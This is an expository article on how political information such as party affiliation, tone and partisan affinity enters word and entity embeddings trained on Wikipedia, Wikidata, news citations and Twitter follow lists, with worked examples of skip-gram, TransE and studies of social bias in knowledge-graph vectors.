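# Political bias in word and entity embeddings from Wikipedia, knowledge graphs and social data

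## Embeddings, factual sources and three kinds of political information

Embeddings are lists of numbers that computers use to represent words, people and organisations. Researchers who study political bias in embeddings want to know which data sources introduce political information, and what kind. The question comes from a comparison in *SocialVec* (Lotan and Minkov, 2021), which found that embeddings from Wikipedia and its sister database Wikidata largely failed to order American news outlets from left to right, while embeddings learned from which accounts people follow together on Twitter came close to the order found in surveys.

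### Vectors, entities and knowledge graphs

An embedding, or vector, is a list of numbers that represents one word or entity. Lotan and Minkov used 100 numbers for each Twitter account and Wikipedia entry and 200 for each Wikidata entry, which are typical sizes. A training program sets the numbers so that similar items end up close together, and what counts as similar depends on the data. Rotating all the vectors together would change their numbers but preserve every distance and angle, so no single number has a fixed meaning. Because no number records "left" or "right", anyone who wants to determine a newspaper's politics has to compare its vector with others.

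The usual way to compare two vectors is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. It equals their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. The dot product is the result of multiplying the vectors number by number and adding up the products, and a vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. In a simplified example with only two numbers per vector, a newspaper is at (3, 4), one politician is at (4, 3) and another is at (4, −3). All three vectors have length 5, because 9 + 16 = 25. The newspaper's dot product with the first politician is 12 + 12 = 24, so their similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. Its dot product with the second is 12 − 12 = 0, so their similarity is 0. Similarity ranges from −1, for vectors that point in opposite directions, to 1, for vectors that point the same way. Length doesn't affect it, so a newspaper at (6, 8) would have the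 same similarities as the one at (3, 4).

Some vectors represent words and others represent entities, which are particular people, organisations, places or works. The word "post" can mean a newspaper, a job or a piece of timber, but the New York Post is a single entity, a daily tabloid. In Wikipedia, an entity is roughly anything with its own article. Lotan and Minkov used the most popular Twitter accounts as their entities.

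A knowledge graph is a database of statements about entities, each with a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Obama, member of, Democratic Party". It can be drawn as a network in which the entities are dots and each statement is a labelled arrow from its subject to its object. One example is Wikidata, which the Wikimedia Foundation runs alongside Wikipedia. The March 2019 version that Lotan and Minkov used had 78 million entities and about 4,000 types of relation. Wikipedia and Wikidata are factual sources in the sense that their stated purpose is to record facts, whereas people follow Twitter accounts for other reasons.

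### Learning vectors from neighbours

Many of these vectors are trained using skip-gram with negative sampling or a close variant. Skip-gram trains a word's vector to help predict the words near it. Computing this prediction in full requires scoring every word in the vocabulary at every position in the text, which is too slow. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, described a faster alternative called negative sampling, which trains the vectors to distinguish pairs of words that occurred together in the text from random pairs.

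The program goes through the text and pairs each word with its neighbours, a few places to either side. These are the true pairs. For each of them it makes *k* false pairs, by keeping the word and drawing *k* neighbours at random, common words more often than rare ones. Every word has two vectors, one for its role as a word and one for its role as somebody else's context, and both start out random. The program takes the dot product of the word vector *w* and the context vector *c* and turns it into a probability with the logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which is close to 1 for large positive numbers and close to 0 for large negative ones. The result is the model's estimate that the pair is true. The program then shifts the vectors a little, so that the estimate goes up for the true pair and down for the false ones. For each true pair, in other words, it tries to increase

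log σ(w·c) + the sum, over the *k* false contexts c′, of log σ(−w·c′).

After training, people usually discard the context vectors and keep the word vectors. No human labels anything as a newspaper, a party or an insult at any point.

Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out what this procedure is aiming at. The answer is a quantity that linguists had used for decades, pointwise mutual information (PMI), which is the logarithm of how much more often two items occur together than chance would produce. Under idealised conditions the best vectors satisfy

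w·c = PMI(w, c) − log k.

Suppose a text yields a million pairs, "senator" is the word in 1,000 of them, "Republican" is the context in 2,000, and the two occur together 40 times. Chance alone would produce 1,000 × 2,000 / 1,000,000 = 2 such pairs, so the PMI is log 20, or about 3.0. With *k* = 5, the program also generates about 10 false copies of the same pair. The model's best estimate of whether a given copy is true therefore follows the proportions, 40 true to 10 false, or odds of 4 to 1. The logistic function turns a dot product into odds of e^(w·c), so the best dot product is log 4, or about 1.39, which equals log 20 minus log 5 and so matches the equation.

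The idealised condition is that every dot product can take its own best value regardless of the others. *InfiniteWalk* (2020), a paper on network embeddings, states this as the assumption that vectors have at least as many numbers as there are words or contexts. Levy and Goldberg's vocabulary, from English Wikipedia, had 189,533 words, so vectors of 100 numbers have to compromise. In their measurements with one false pair per true pair, trained vectors missed the best possible value of the training objective by 31.4% at 100 numbers per vector and by 7.4% at 1,000. With fifteen false pairs per true pair, they missed it by less than 8% at both sizes. The compromise favours common pairs because the objective gives more weight to errors on them, so one would expect a frequently mentioned newspaper to get a more accurate vector than an obscure one.

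The equation relates a word vector to a context vector, but cosine similarity is usually used to compare two word vectors. Two words that appear in the same contexts need similar dot products with those context vectors, so they should end up with similar vectors even if they never appear in the same sentence. Levy and Goldberg found this plausible but knew of no formal proof.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, describe much of what happens in word vectors of realistic size. In their approximation of the training method, word vectors with 100 numbers each keep the 100 strongest patterns in a table very close to the PMI table and lose the rest. This suggests that such vectors will preserve a divide between two political camps only if it accounts for a good deal of who occurs with whom in the source.

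Word vectors can capture relationships from indirect evidence. Karkada and colleagues found that the twelve months form a circle in word vectors trained on Wikipedia. The circle remained after they removed all the statistics that link one month directly to another, because other seasonal words carried the same information. They found a similar circle inside Gemma 2 2B, a language model from Google, so co-occurrence counts seem to shape much larger models too. They did not test politics, but if the same mechanism works there, two newspapers could have similar vectors purely because the same names appear around both.

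The PMI argument needs only pairs and counts, so it is not limited to words. *Comprehend DeepWalk as Matrix Factorization* (2015) derives the same equation for the nodes of a network. The context of a newspaper can therefore be the sentence around its name, the pages its encyclopedia article links to, or the other accounts on a single user's follow list. Wikipedia2Vec, the method behind the Wikipedia vectors, uses sentences and links, while SocialVec, the Twitter method, uses follow lists. The equation does not describe TransE, the method behind the Wikidata vectors, which treats each relation as a shift from subject to object.

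The choice of context largely determines which people count as similar. An article about an election repeatedly names both candidates, so political rivals have a high PMI in an encyclopedia. Lotan and Minkov point out that people on Twitter typically follow accounts that share their politics. Each candidate should therefore have stronger ties to allies than to the rival in follow lists.

### Recorded affiliation, tone and partisan affinity

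"Political bias" can refer to at least three kinds of information in a source. For example, these do not agree for the New York Post, a newspaper owned by Rupert Murdoch's News Corp.

A recorded affiliation is a political fact that a source states outright, such as a person's party membership. For a newspaper, it can be an endorsement reported in an encyclopedia, such as the New York Post's endorsement of Donald Trump for re-election in October 2020. Such facts have dates, but an ordinary vector has no place to store a date. The Post leaned liberal and supported trade unions under Dorothy Schiff, who bought it in 1939 and sold it to Rupert Murdoch in 1976, so a vector trained on its whole history blends two rather different versions of the paper. The records are also incomplete, because encyclopedia editors fill in the political alignment field in the fact boxes of only some newspapers, and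 a fact stated in an article's text may be missing from the structured data beside it.

Tone is how favourably or unfavourably a source writes about one political side compared with the other. In 1980 the Columbia Journalism Review called the Post "a force for evil". This is very unfavourable, but it is political tone only if the magazine went easier on liberal papers with the same faults. Tone also gets into vectors crudely, because a method that counts neighbouring words does not distinguish an encyclopedia that calls a newspaper evil from one that quotes somebody else doing so.

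Partisan affinity is the tendency of people, outlets and brands to share supporters from the same political camp. For *The Political Gap in Americans’ News Sources*, Pew Research Center asked 9,482 American adults in March 2025 where they regularly get their news. The New York Post was named by 8% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans, and Fox News by 18% and 57% (both groups include independents who lean that way). The Post's average reader was just to the right of the average adult. The Post endorsed Trump but draws on both parties almost equally, so guessing its audience from its endorsement would place that audience too far to the right. Pew measured only the outlets' audiences and did not classify what the outlets publish.

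A source can contain any one of these kinds of political information and lack the others. The statement "Obama, member of, Democratic Party" gives an affiliation, but it has no adjectives to give it a tone and doesn't show who admires Obama or what else they like. A follow list has no sentences, so it contains no praise or blame, and it records no memberships, but a million such lists show in great detail which outlets and politicians share followers. A sneering profile of a politician has a tone, but it may never mention a party or a voter.

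In practice, the three kinds of political information are correlated, since members of a party tend to attract the same followers. A program can therefore often predict one kind from another. A knowledge graph that lists every politician's party is probably a decent starting point for predicting which politicians share supporters. It helps much less with newspapers, which have no party to list.

Researchers mostly use two scores to check such guesses. When the right answer is a ranking, such as outlets from left to right, they use Spearman correlation, which is 1 if the predicted and correct rankings match, −1 if one is the reverse of the other and about 0 if they are unrelated. When the right answer is one of two groups, such as Democrat or Republican, they use ROC AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen member of one group above a randomly chosen member of the other.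 An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Both scores depend only on order, so shifting every outlet's predicted position to the left by the same amount would change neither.

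## How Wikipedia's text and links become vectors

Lotan and Minkov made their Wikipedia vectors with Wikipedia2Vec, a free program that runs on a downloaded copy of the encyclopedia. It learns vectors for words and articles in the same space, so researchers can compare a newspaper's vector with a politician's, or either one with the vector for a word such as "conservative".

### Three predictions from one election article

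*Wikipedia2Vec* (Yamada, Asai and colleagues, 2018) describes the training as three skip-gram tasks that run together. Wikipedia's article on the 2018 Senate election in Texas provides training examples for all three. A sentence in its introduction begins "Republican incumbent Ted Cruz won re-election to a second term" and ends "defeating Democratic Congressman Beto O'Rourke", and both men's names link to their own articles.

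The first task is ordinary skip-gram on words, and it trains only word vectors. Yamada and colleagues used five words on either side of each word in their tests, so the program would pair "term" with "won", "re-election", "to", "a" and "second" before it, and "defeating", "Democratic", "Congressman", "Beto" and "O'Rourke" after it.

The program learns entity vectors from hyperlinks by using each linked entity to predict the words around the link. The link to Ted Cruz has "Republican" and "incumbent" just before it and "won" and "re-election" just after it, while the link to O'Rourke follows "defeating", "Democratic" and "Congressman". Recorded affiliation therefore gets into these vectors, at least for politicians, because their names, unlike those of newspapers, often appear with a party label.

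Wikipedia tells editors to link a name only the first time it appears on a page, which leaves most mentions unlinked, so the program adds its own links. It builds a dictionary of every name that editors have linked anywhere in Wikipedia, with the articles those links lead to. It then links a name if the page already links to one of the possible articles, or if there is only one possible article. "Cruz" could refer to many people, but on this page it should become a link to Ted Cruz. The program can then use both names in a later sentence that begins "On Election Day, Cruz defeated O'Rourke by a margin of just". The words "On", "Election", "Day", "defeated", "by", "a" and "margin" all fall within five words of each name. Sentences about a contest tend to give opponents shared words in this way, because they usually name both the winner and the loser.

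The last task uses only the link graph, in which two articles are neighbours if either one links to the other. The program predicts an entity's neighbours from its vector. The Texas article links to both candidates, so it is a neighbour of both, and their articles presumably link to the Senate and to Texas. Training the program to predict these shared neighbours moves the two men's vectors closer together, even if neither man's article links to the other's.

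The program adds up the errors from the three tasks with equal weight:

L = L(words) + L(hyperlinks) + L(link graph)

Each term is the negative sum of log P(context | item) over all the pairs in that task, and negative sampling again replaces the slow full calculation of P. The second and third tasks share one vector for Cruz, so that vector is trained to predict both the words around his name and the articles linked to his.

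Yamada and colleagues tested how much each part matters by comparing cosine similarities with people's relatedness scores for 21 entities, each paired with 20 others. The Spearman correlation was 0.71 for the full program, 0.69 without the automatic links and 0.61 without the link graph. Links between articles are evidently a useful guide to which entities people consider related. Related entities can be rivals, though. In an example from the paper, the entities nearest to the programming language Python are Ruby and Perl, which are alternatives to it.

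The program skips tables and infoboxes (boxes of key facts), including the infoboxes that give some newspapers' political alignment. If the article's text doesn't also state the alignment, that information doesn't go into the newspaper's vector.

### What the neutrality policy governs

Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy might explain the weak political signal in its vectors. The policy is non-negotiable on English Wikipedia. Editors must represent all the significant views that reliable sources have published, fairly and in proportion to their prominence in those sources, not their popularity with editors or the public. They must attribute opinions to the people who hold them and prefer non-judgemental wording. They may use biased sources as long as the article balances them.

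*Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (2025) notes that scholars have done surprisingly little rigorous work on Wikipedia's neutral point of view (NPOV) policy and its use. The rules may change. In March 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation announced a working group on common standards for its projects' neutrality policies (JPxG, Oltrepier and HaeB, 2025, *WMF to explore "common standards" for NPOV policies*). By June 2026 editors were commenting on a proposed global standard, according to Wikipedia's community newspaper, The Signpost (2026).

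The policy doesn't remove partisan affinity, because it lets editors record who sides with whom. The Texas article has long lists of endorsements, with Donald Trump and the radio host Laura Ingraham on Cruz's side and Beyoncé and Willie Nelson on O'Rourke's. These lists are neutral in tone, but a reader could learn a lot about the two camps from them.

The vectors may lose much of this anyway. Yamada and colleagues leave out "semi-structured data such as tables and infoboxes", which may or may not include lists like these. If the lists are included, the link graph connects all four endorsers to the same election article but doesn't record whom they endorsed. The hyperlink task might preserve a little of this, because the words next to an endorser's name can come from the entry for another supporter of the same candidate. For example, the words just before Ingraham's name are "Ray Hunt, past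 HPOU president", from the entry for a former head of the Houston police officers' union.

The mixing of opponents seems to come mainly from organising pages by topic. Suppose a Cruz supporter rewrote the Texas article, replacing "defeated" with "crushed" and adding a few rude adjectives for O'Rourke. O'Rourke's vector would move a little towards those adjectives, but the two men would still appear in the same sentences, and every link could stay where it was. Now suppose the wording stayed neutral, but Wikipedia had one article for each party's campaign and none for the election. The rivals would then share far fewer words and links.

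The two aren't fully separate, because the policy also covers organisation. It forbids "POV forks", which are extra articles that editors create to get around the neutrality rules, often to emphasise one side of a subject that already has an article. All the significant views on a subject are supposed to be in one article, with spin-offs allowed if it gets too long. As a result, some opponents appear in the same article who might otherwise be in separate ones. The rule is hardly needed for elections, since any article about a race has to name the candidates.

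### News sites that cite their opponents

News sites are a useful comparison because they share no neutrality policy and many are openly partisan. If neutral wording were the reason political opponents' vectors mix, vectors learned from news sites' citations of one another should separate into political camps.

Ye (2019) collected 23.4 million articles between September 2017 and February 2018 for *MediaRank*, a system that ranks news sites by quality. Each article cited at least one news source, and together they contained about 65 million citations. Two thirds of these were to the site that published the article, and the remaining 22 million were to other sites. Removing the self-citations left a network of 50,696 sites and 1.9 million directed links, each weighted by the number of times one site cited the other.

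Ye turned this network into vectors with Node2Vec, which takes random walks from site to site and treats each walk as a sentence for skip-gram to learn from. Ye then used t-SNE to reduce each vector to a point on a flat plot, mostly keeping close neighbours close. All the major languages formed strong clusters when Ye coloured the points by language, and English split into several smaller national ones. No large clusters appeared when the political news sites were coloured by party leaning. Ye concluded that news sites cite each other despite their political differences.

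The party colours came from the sites' own articles. A program found the names of politicians, including about 12,800 Republicans and 11,800 Democrats, and scored the sentences around them as positive, neutral or negative. A site's score for a party is its positive share minus its negative share, divided by the sum of the two. The Los Angeles Times scored 0.06 for Democrats and 0.00 for Republicans, while Breitbart, a far-right site, scored 0.03 for Democrats and 0.09 for Republicans. These gaps are small and measure tone, so the plot can't show whether sites with similar audiences cite each other.

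The labels are also noisy. Ye's best method matched the left or right labels of two media-rating organisations, AllSides and Media Bias/Fact Check, for 76% of 71 sites and 68% of several hundred, respectively. Random guessing got about 50%. Still, if left-leaning sites had a cluster to themselves, about two thirds of it would be coloured correctly at an error rate of 32%. The errors could easily hide a mild tendency for left and right sites to separate, but probably not a clean split.

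A two-dimensional plot is better at showing that a pattern exists than that it doesn't. This one reveals clear clusters by language, so the lack of comparable clusters by party leaning is informative. But t-SNE discards most of the information in each vector, so left and right sites could differ in ways the plot doesn't show. Only about a tenth of the sites were American, so an American divide may also be hard to see in a plot of the whole world's press. Ye also judged the clusters by eye. A firmer test would find each American site's nearest neighbours using the full vectors, then check whether they share its leaning more often than expected by chance.

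Ye treats a citation as an endorsement by a fellow journalist. This is often right, but a conservative site can also cite the New York Times to attack it. The network doesn't distinguish between the two, just as Wikipedia's link graph doesn't distinguish between links to allies and links to opponents. So the plot gives modest support to the argument about topics. Sites that cover the same stories cite one another even though no neutrality policy requires it.

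### When the topic is one side's cause

Outside articles about contests, Wikipedia's links do separate opposing sides on some subjects. Menghini, Anagnostopoulos and Upfal (2020), in *How Inclusive Are Wikipedia's Hyperlinks in Articles Covering Polarizing Topics?*, studied abortion, cannabis, guns, evolution, racism and LGBT rights in the English Wikipedia of September 2020. They used Wikipedia's categories to sort the articles on each topic into two sides. For abortion, they took 469 articles from the category "Anti-abortion movement" and its subcategories, and 291 from "Abortion-rights movement".

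On average, fewer than a quarter of the links among these articles crossed to the other side. If links were placed at random, with each article keeping its number of links, about half would cross. The article on abortion-rights movements had 15 links to articles on its own side and 3 to the other, and the one on anti-abortion movements had 18 to its own side and 1 to the other. Only about one article in four linked to the opposing side.

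Menghini and colleagues then simulated readers who start on one side and click links at random. With one click, they were on average 12 times less likely to reach an article on the opposing side than another on their own. They were still more likely to see their own side after four or five clicks. Adding data on which links real readers click made crossing to the other side somewhat more likely, but it raised the chance of staying on the same side more.

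This is a serious qualification because Wikipedia2Vec's link graph is made of the same kind of links. Two anti-abortion groups should share many neighbours and get similar vectors, with an abortion-rights group somewhat further away. The link imbalance also counts against the idea that the neutrality policy removes affinity, since these articles were all subject to that policy, and its rule on due weight covers links. Menghini and colleagues ask whether such an imbalance is compatible with neutrality, but grant that it seems natural for an article about an anti-abortion organisation to link mostly to anti-abortion subjects.

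That last point may explain why their results differ from the Texas example. Editors link by topic in both cases. An election article links to both sides because it covers a contest between them, while an advocacy group's article links mostly to one side because most of what is relevant to its cause is on that side.

The two sides are probably less separated in the vectors than the simulated readers suggest, because links within a topic are only a small part of what the program uses. On abortion, 302 links crossed between the two sides, but more than 51,000 links led to them from other articles. Articles about courts, states and politicians could easily link to both sides and pull their vectors together. Menghini and colleagues did not count how many of these articles link to both sides, so the size of this effect is unknown.

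Their study covers movements and causes but not newspapers. A Wikipedia article on a general newspaper deals with its city, owners, editors and history. The New York Post and the New York Times share a city and a trade, and much of what their articles link to will reflect that, even if their readers disagree politically. Wikipedia's vectors should therefore place advocacy groups politically much more accurately than newspapers. Accuracy for politicians should be somewhere in between, because the text gives their parties but their elections link them to their opponents.

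## How Wikidata's statements become vectors

Wikidata states many politicians' parties outright, but TransE, the method that produced its vectors, gives a politician's party no more weight than a birthplace or a university. The vectors therefore may not separate the parties more clearly than vectors made from Wikipedia's prose. For most newspapers and journalists, Wikidata may contain no political statement to learn from.

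### Relations as shifts

TransE comes from Bordes, Usunier and colleagues, in *Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data*, who wanted to fill in missing facts in knowledge graphs. Every entity has a vector, and so does every relation. For a true statement, the subject's vector plus the relation's vector should land near the object's vector:

subject + relation ≈ object

Suppose each vector has two numbers, Obama is at (1, 2), and the relation "member of" is the shift (3, −1). The Democratic Party should then be near the sum of the two, (4, 1). The same shift should take every other Democrat to the same place, so all Democrats should be near (1, 2).

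TransE is much less accurate without the shifts. Bordes and colleagues hid the subject or object of true statements about 14,951 entities from Freebase, an older knowledge graph, and had TransE rank all the entities as replacements. It put the right one in its top ten 47% of the time. With every shift set to zero, so that subjects only had to be close to their objects, it did so 6% of the time.

Like skip-gram, TransE trains on false examples as well as true ones. The program makes a false statement by replacing the subject or the object of a true one with a random entity. It then measures how far subject plus relation is from the object in each, and tries to reduce

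max(0, γ + distance in the true statement − distance in the false one).

The number γ is a margin. When the false statement misses by at least γ more than the true one, the error for that pair is zero and the program makes no adjustment for it. The program also keeps every entity vector at length 1, because otherwise it could reduce the error just by making the vectors longer.

Facebook AI (2019) released the Wikidata vectors as the first published embeddings of the full graph. *PyTorch-BigGraph* (Lerer, Wu and colleagues, 2019) presents the software of the same name that produced them, which was designed for graphs with billions of entities. Its version of TransE uses cosine similarity instead of distance. To make false statements for training, the software by default draws half of the replacement entities uniformly and half in proportion to how often they occur in the data. It mixes the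 two because a model trained only with uniform draws could do well by giving every common entity a high score, while one trained only with proportional draws would not be penalized for giving rare entities high scores.

### A politician as an average

A simplified case shows how much one statement can move a vector. Suppose that all the other vectors are fixed, that there are no false statements, and that the program minimises squared distances over a person's *n* statements. If the person's vector is *p*, and statement *i* has relation *r*ᵢ and object *o*ᵢ, the total to minimise is

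the sum over *i* of |*p* + *r*ᵢ − *o*ᵢ|².

Setting its derivative to zero gives

*p* = (1/*n*) × the sum over *i* of (*o*ᵢ − *r*ᵢ).

Any single statement would put the person exactly at the object minus the relation. The best compromise is the average of these positions.

Now take two senators with ten statements each. They share nine, such as their citizenship, occupation and home state, and differ only in party. When one vector is subtracted from the other, the nine shared statements cancel, and so does the relation "member of", which appears in both party statements. What remains is

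Democrat − Republican = (1/10) × (Democratic Party − Republican Party).

The senators are a tenth as far apart as their parties. If the party vectors have length 1 and are at right angles, they are about 1.41 apart, and the senators are about 0.14 apart. Two vectors of length 1 at that distance have a cosine similarity of 0.99. A different birthplace would separate the senators as much as a different party does, provided the two cities' vectors are as far apart as the two parties' vectors. With fifty statements each, the senators would be a fiftieth as far apart as their parties.

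Real senators would differ more than this, since some of their other statements correlate with party, such as a post in a party organisation. Other statements make rivals more similar. Wikidata can record that someone stood in a particular election, and all the candidates in that election share the statement.

The averaging formula has some experimental support. In *Inductively Representing Out-of-Knowledge-Graph Entities by Optimal Estimation Under Translational Assumptions* (2020), Dai, Zheng and colleagues used it to give vectors to entities missing from the training data. For each known statement about a new entity, they computed object minus relation (or subject plus relation, if the entity was the object). They then averaged the results and used the average to predict further facts. They scored the predictions by mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the right answer's position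 in the list. A plain average scored 0.361. A weighted average, in which statements counted for more if their relation was relevant to the question, scored 0.462, compared with 0.394 for the best earlier method.

So the plain average is useful, but it loses information that a weighted average keeps. This is a problem for anyone who wants to extract political information from a ready-made vector. Dai and colleagues could recompute the weights for each kind of question, but a published Wikidata vector is fixed before anyone asks about politics.

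The simplification leaves out three things. Keeping vectors at length 1 matters least here, because cosine similarity ignores length. Joint training matters more, because the parties' vectors move too. If memberships were the parties' only statements, each party's best position would be its average member plus the shift for "member of". The gap between the parties would then equal the gap between their average members. But in the example the gap between average members is a tenth of the gap between parties, so both gaps would have to be zero. Training on true statements alone would therefore put both parties, and all their senators, in the same place.

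False statements prevent this. When one of them puts a Republican senator in the Democratic Party, the program moves the senator's and the party's vectors further apart. A uniform draw from 78 million entities will almost never pick the Democratic Party, but drawing entities in proportion to their frequency will pick it more often. Lerer and colleagues also describe making false statements with entities from the same batch, and for graphs with few types of relation, they fill each batch with statements that share one type. If the Wikidata training worked like this, many of the false objects for a statement about party membership would have been other parties, which would help keep the parties apart.

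The true gap between two senators could therefore be larger or smaller than a tenth. But the margin formula doesn't reward separating Democrats and Republicans any further than is needed to get their party right, so the program can predict everyone's party correctly and still place opponents side by side.

### Which political facts Wikidata holds

Wikidata's main political fact about a person is party membership, often with start and end dates. In *Quotegraph*, Čuljak, West and colleagues (2025) used it to find the parties of people quoted or mentioned in the news. If someone had changed parties, the researchers chose the one that matched the date of the quotation, or the last one listed if there were no dates.

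The pre-trained vectors can't do this. According to PyTorch-BigGraph's *Pre-trained embeddings*, their source was the "truthy" export of Wikidata from March 2019, a simplified version that omits details such as start and end dates. An old membership that survives in the export looks the same as a current one. Wittenborg, Remmo and colleagues (2026), in *Speaker Mining*, had a similar problem when they first used Wikidata to study German talk shows. Because they ignored the dates of party memberships, their timeline showed Bündnis Sahra Wagenknecht in 2012, although the party was founded in 2024.

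The export also contains dates and pieces of text, such as names in different languages, and PyTorch-BigGraph treated these as entities too. A name that belongs to only one person would have little effect on that person's vector, because the program can put the name's vector wherever it fits best. But a text that thousands of people share, such as the description "American politician", would pull the vectors of members of both parties together.

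Wikidata has few political facts about people outside party politics. Wittenborg and colleagues measured how often it recorded properties such as party and ideology for 8,287 guests on ten programmes, mostly German talk shows. Depending on the programme, it gave a party for about 2% to 23% of guests and a political ideology for 0% to 3%. These figures may be too low, because the study linked only 62% of the people in its data to Wikidata items and counted unlinked guests as having no properties. Dividing by 62% would still raise the highest ideology figure to only about 5%. The low party figures are partly accurate, since many guests presumably belong to no party. But people without a party can have well-known political views, and Wikidata usually doesn't record those views.

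Wikidata can lack even a journalist's employer. Robin Alexander was deputy editor-in-chief of the newspaper Die Welt from 2019 to 2025 and appeared 131 times in the programmes, but the employer field in Alexander's Wikidata entry was empty. If such gaps are common, Wikidata often lacks one of the few links between a newspaper and the politics of its writers.

Wittenborg and colleagues counted people, not outlets or brands. Wikidata editors can record a newspaper's political alignment, but statements about its country, language, owner and headquarters are more typical. A brand's statements cover its industry, founder and parent company. The vectors also date from seven years before the count of talk-show guests, and there is little reason to think Wikidata's political coverage was better then.

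The statements Wikidata does record can be politically contested. Kraft and Usbeck (2022), in *The Lifecycle of "Facts"*, describe an experiment by Demartini (2019) that asked crowd workers whether Catalonia is part of Spain. Their answers differed widely, although the question was meant to be factual. An editor who records one answer puts a political judgement about Catalonia into the graph, but that judgement has no bearing on which newspapers share readers.

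### Shared statements and near neighbours

If a vector is roughly an average over statements, entities that share many statements should be close together. Hubert, Paulheim and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Do Similar Entities have Similar Embeddings?* for eight training methods, including TransE, on six fairly small knowledge graphs. They defined the similarity of two entities as the number of statements they share divided by the number of different statements they have between them. In their example, Bob and Julie both play the guitar but live in different cities and have different friends. They share one of five different statements, so their similarity is 0.2. A second version also includes statements one step away, so it counts the fact that their cities are in the same country as something they share.

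Hubert and colleagues then listed each entity's nearest neighbours once by shared statements and once by cosine similarity. They compared the two lists using rank-biased overlap, which is the share of entries the lists have in common, averaged over the top one, the top two and so on. If one list is A, B, C and the other is A, D, B, the shares are 1, 1/2 and 2/3, and the overlap is 0.72, compared with 1 for identical lists.

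The overlap between TransE's ten nearest neighbours and the entities with the most similar direct statements ranged from 0.10 to 0.46 across the six graphs. Most of the neighbours were therefore not the most similar entities by this measure. The overlap was lowest on Codex-M, a set of 17,050 entities taken from Wikidata. ConvE, a method based on a neural network, reached 0.34 on the same data, so TransE's low score there was at least partly due to the method.

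The results also varied by type of entity. TransE scored 0.64 for Spanish municipalities in one graph but only 0.12 for periodicals in another, where ConvE scored 0.64. If this carries over to the full Wikidata, adding a political alignment to every newspaper's entry might not give newspapers with the same alignment similar vectors. Whether it does carry over is very uncertain, because the periodicals came from a Freebase sample of 14,541 entities, and vectors trained on 78 million could behave differently.

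A few relations can account for most of the statements that neighbouring entities share. Of the statements that musical groups shared with their ten nearest neighbours in TransE, 85% were about genre, 12% about place of founding, and 2% about awards. For newspapers, country and language would probably dominate.

Hubert and colleagues found that a method's success at predicting missing facts correlated with placing similar entities close together on some measures, but hardly at all on others. They advise against choosing a method for similarity tasks by how well it predicts them.

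### Stereotypes about occupations

Several studies have found social bias in knowledge-graph vectors, so the vectors can hold more than isolated facts. Fisher, Palfrey and colleagues (2019) published the first, *Measuring social bias in knowledge graph embeddings*. They used PyTorch-BigGraph to train TransE vectors on Wikidata, with 200 numbers per vector, as in the pre-trained ones.

Fisher and colleagues argue against using closeness between vectors to look for bias here. A person's vector can be closer to "nurse" than to "doctor" while the sum of that vector and the relation "has profession" is closer to "doctor", and the program uses the sum to make its predictions. Comparing individuals doesn't work well either. When they compared Barack and Michelle Obama's scores for every profession, "military commander" ranked among the twenty most female professions, although Wikidata had 1,077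 male military commanders and no female ones. Comparing Donald and Melania Trump produced almost entirely different lists. An individual's scores evidently depend too much on everything else Wikidata records about that person.

Their solution was to move a person's vector slightly in the direction that makes the model more confident that the person is male and less confident that the person is female. They then checked whether the score for each profession went up or down, and averaged the changes over everyone in the graph. In their version of TransE, the score of a statement is the dot product of (subject + relation) with the object. The move is therefore a small multiple α of (male − female), and the change in the score for "banker" is

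α × (male − female) · banker.

In TransE, the person's vector drops out of the formula, so averaging over everyone makes no difference. The measure depends only on how far the profession's vector points towards "male" and away from "female".

It gave high male scores to bankers (0.121) and engineers (0.103), and high female scores to nuns (0.174), homekeepers (0.120) and nurses (0.108). The scores mostly follow the numbers of men and women in each occupation in Wikidata, which had 6,664 male bankers and 280 female ones. But priests had a lower male score than bankers, at 0.089, even though 99% of them were men.

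Fisher and colleagues applied the same method to other traits by replacing "male" and "female" with two religions, ethnicities or nationalities. The embeddings associated "editor" more with Catholics than with Muslims, and "human rights activist" more with Muslims. They associated "professional wrestler" more with Americans than with Britons. They also associated "economist" and "entrepreneur" more with Jewish people than with African Americans, associations that the paper treats as potentially harmful stereotypes.

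The paper's most surprising case is "publisher", which was also more strongly associated with Jewish people, although Wikidata had 16 Jewish publishers and 18 African American ones. Wikidata labelled only 1,588 people as Jewish and 16,280 as African American, so publishers were about nine times as common among the people labelled Jewish. The vectors' association therefore fits the data quite well.

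Other studies have also found such associations but raise doubts about the details. According to Kraft and Usbeck, Bourli and Pitoura (2020) looked for analogies in TransE vectors of Wikidata, and the strongest was "woman is to fashion model as man is to businessperson", but other high-ranking analogies were much less stereotypical. Kraft and Usbeck also report that Keidar and colleagues (2021) found Fisher's measure unsuitable for comparing different kinds of vectors.

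In *Diversity matters* (2023), Das, Guda and colleagues trained vectors on Wikidata's entries for people from thirteen countries and regions, using both TransE and ComplEx, a method based on complex numbers, and ranked occupations by Fisher's measure. The two methods agreed little better than chance on which occupations were most biased. For the United States, the number of occupations on both methods' lists of the 80 most male, divided by the number on at least one of the lists, was 0.01. For the most female occupations, it was 0.05. Two random selections of 80 from the 1,886 American occupations would score about 0.02. Kenya's scores were much higher, at 0.70 and 0.63, but it had only 100 occupations, so random lists of 80 would score about 0.67.

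Das and colleagues also conclude that training alters the bias in the data, because the occupations with the largest gender gaps in Wikidata ranked much lower by Fisher's measure. Their use of two different measures weakens this evidence. They measured the gap in the data as the share of men with an occupation minus the share of women with it, which tends to be larger for common occupations such as footballer and politician. Fisher's measure doesn't have this tendency, so the rankings could differ even if training preserved the bias perfectly.

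A later audit, *Social Biases in Knowledge Representations of Wikidata* (Das and Soni, 2025), tested predictions instead, covering 21 countries and regions. For each occupation, Das and Soni hid the occupation statement for half of the people who had it, trained vectors on the remaining data and used a classifier to predict the hidden statements. With TransE vectors, the classifier's average AUC was 0.93, so a person's occupation can be predicted well from their other statements. Among people who had a given occupation, it correctly identified 90% of the men and 86% of the women, a modest gap.

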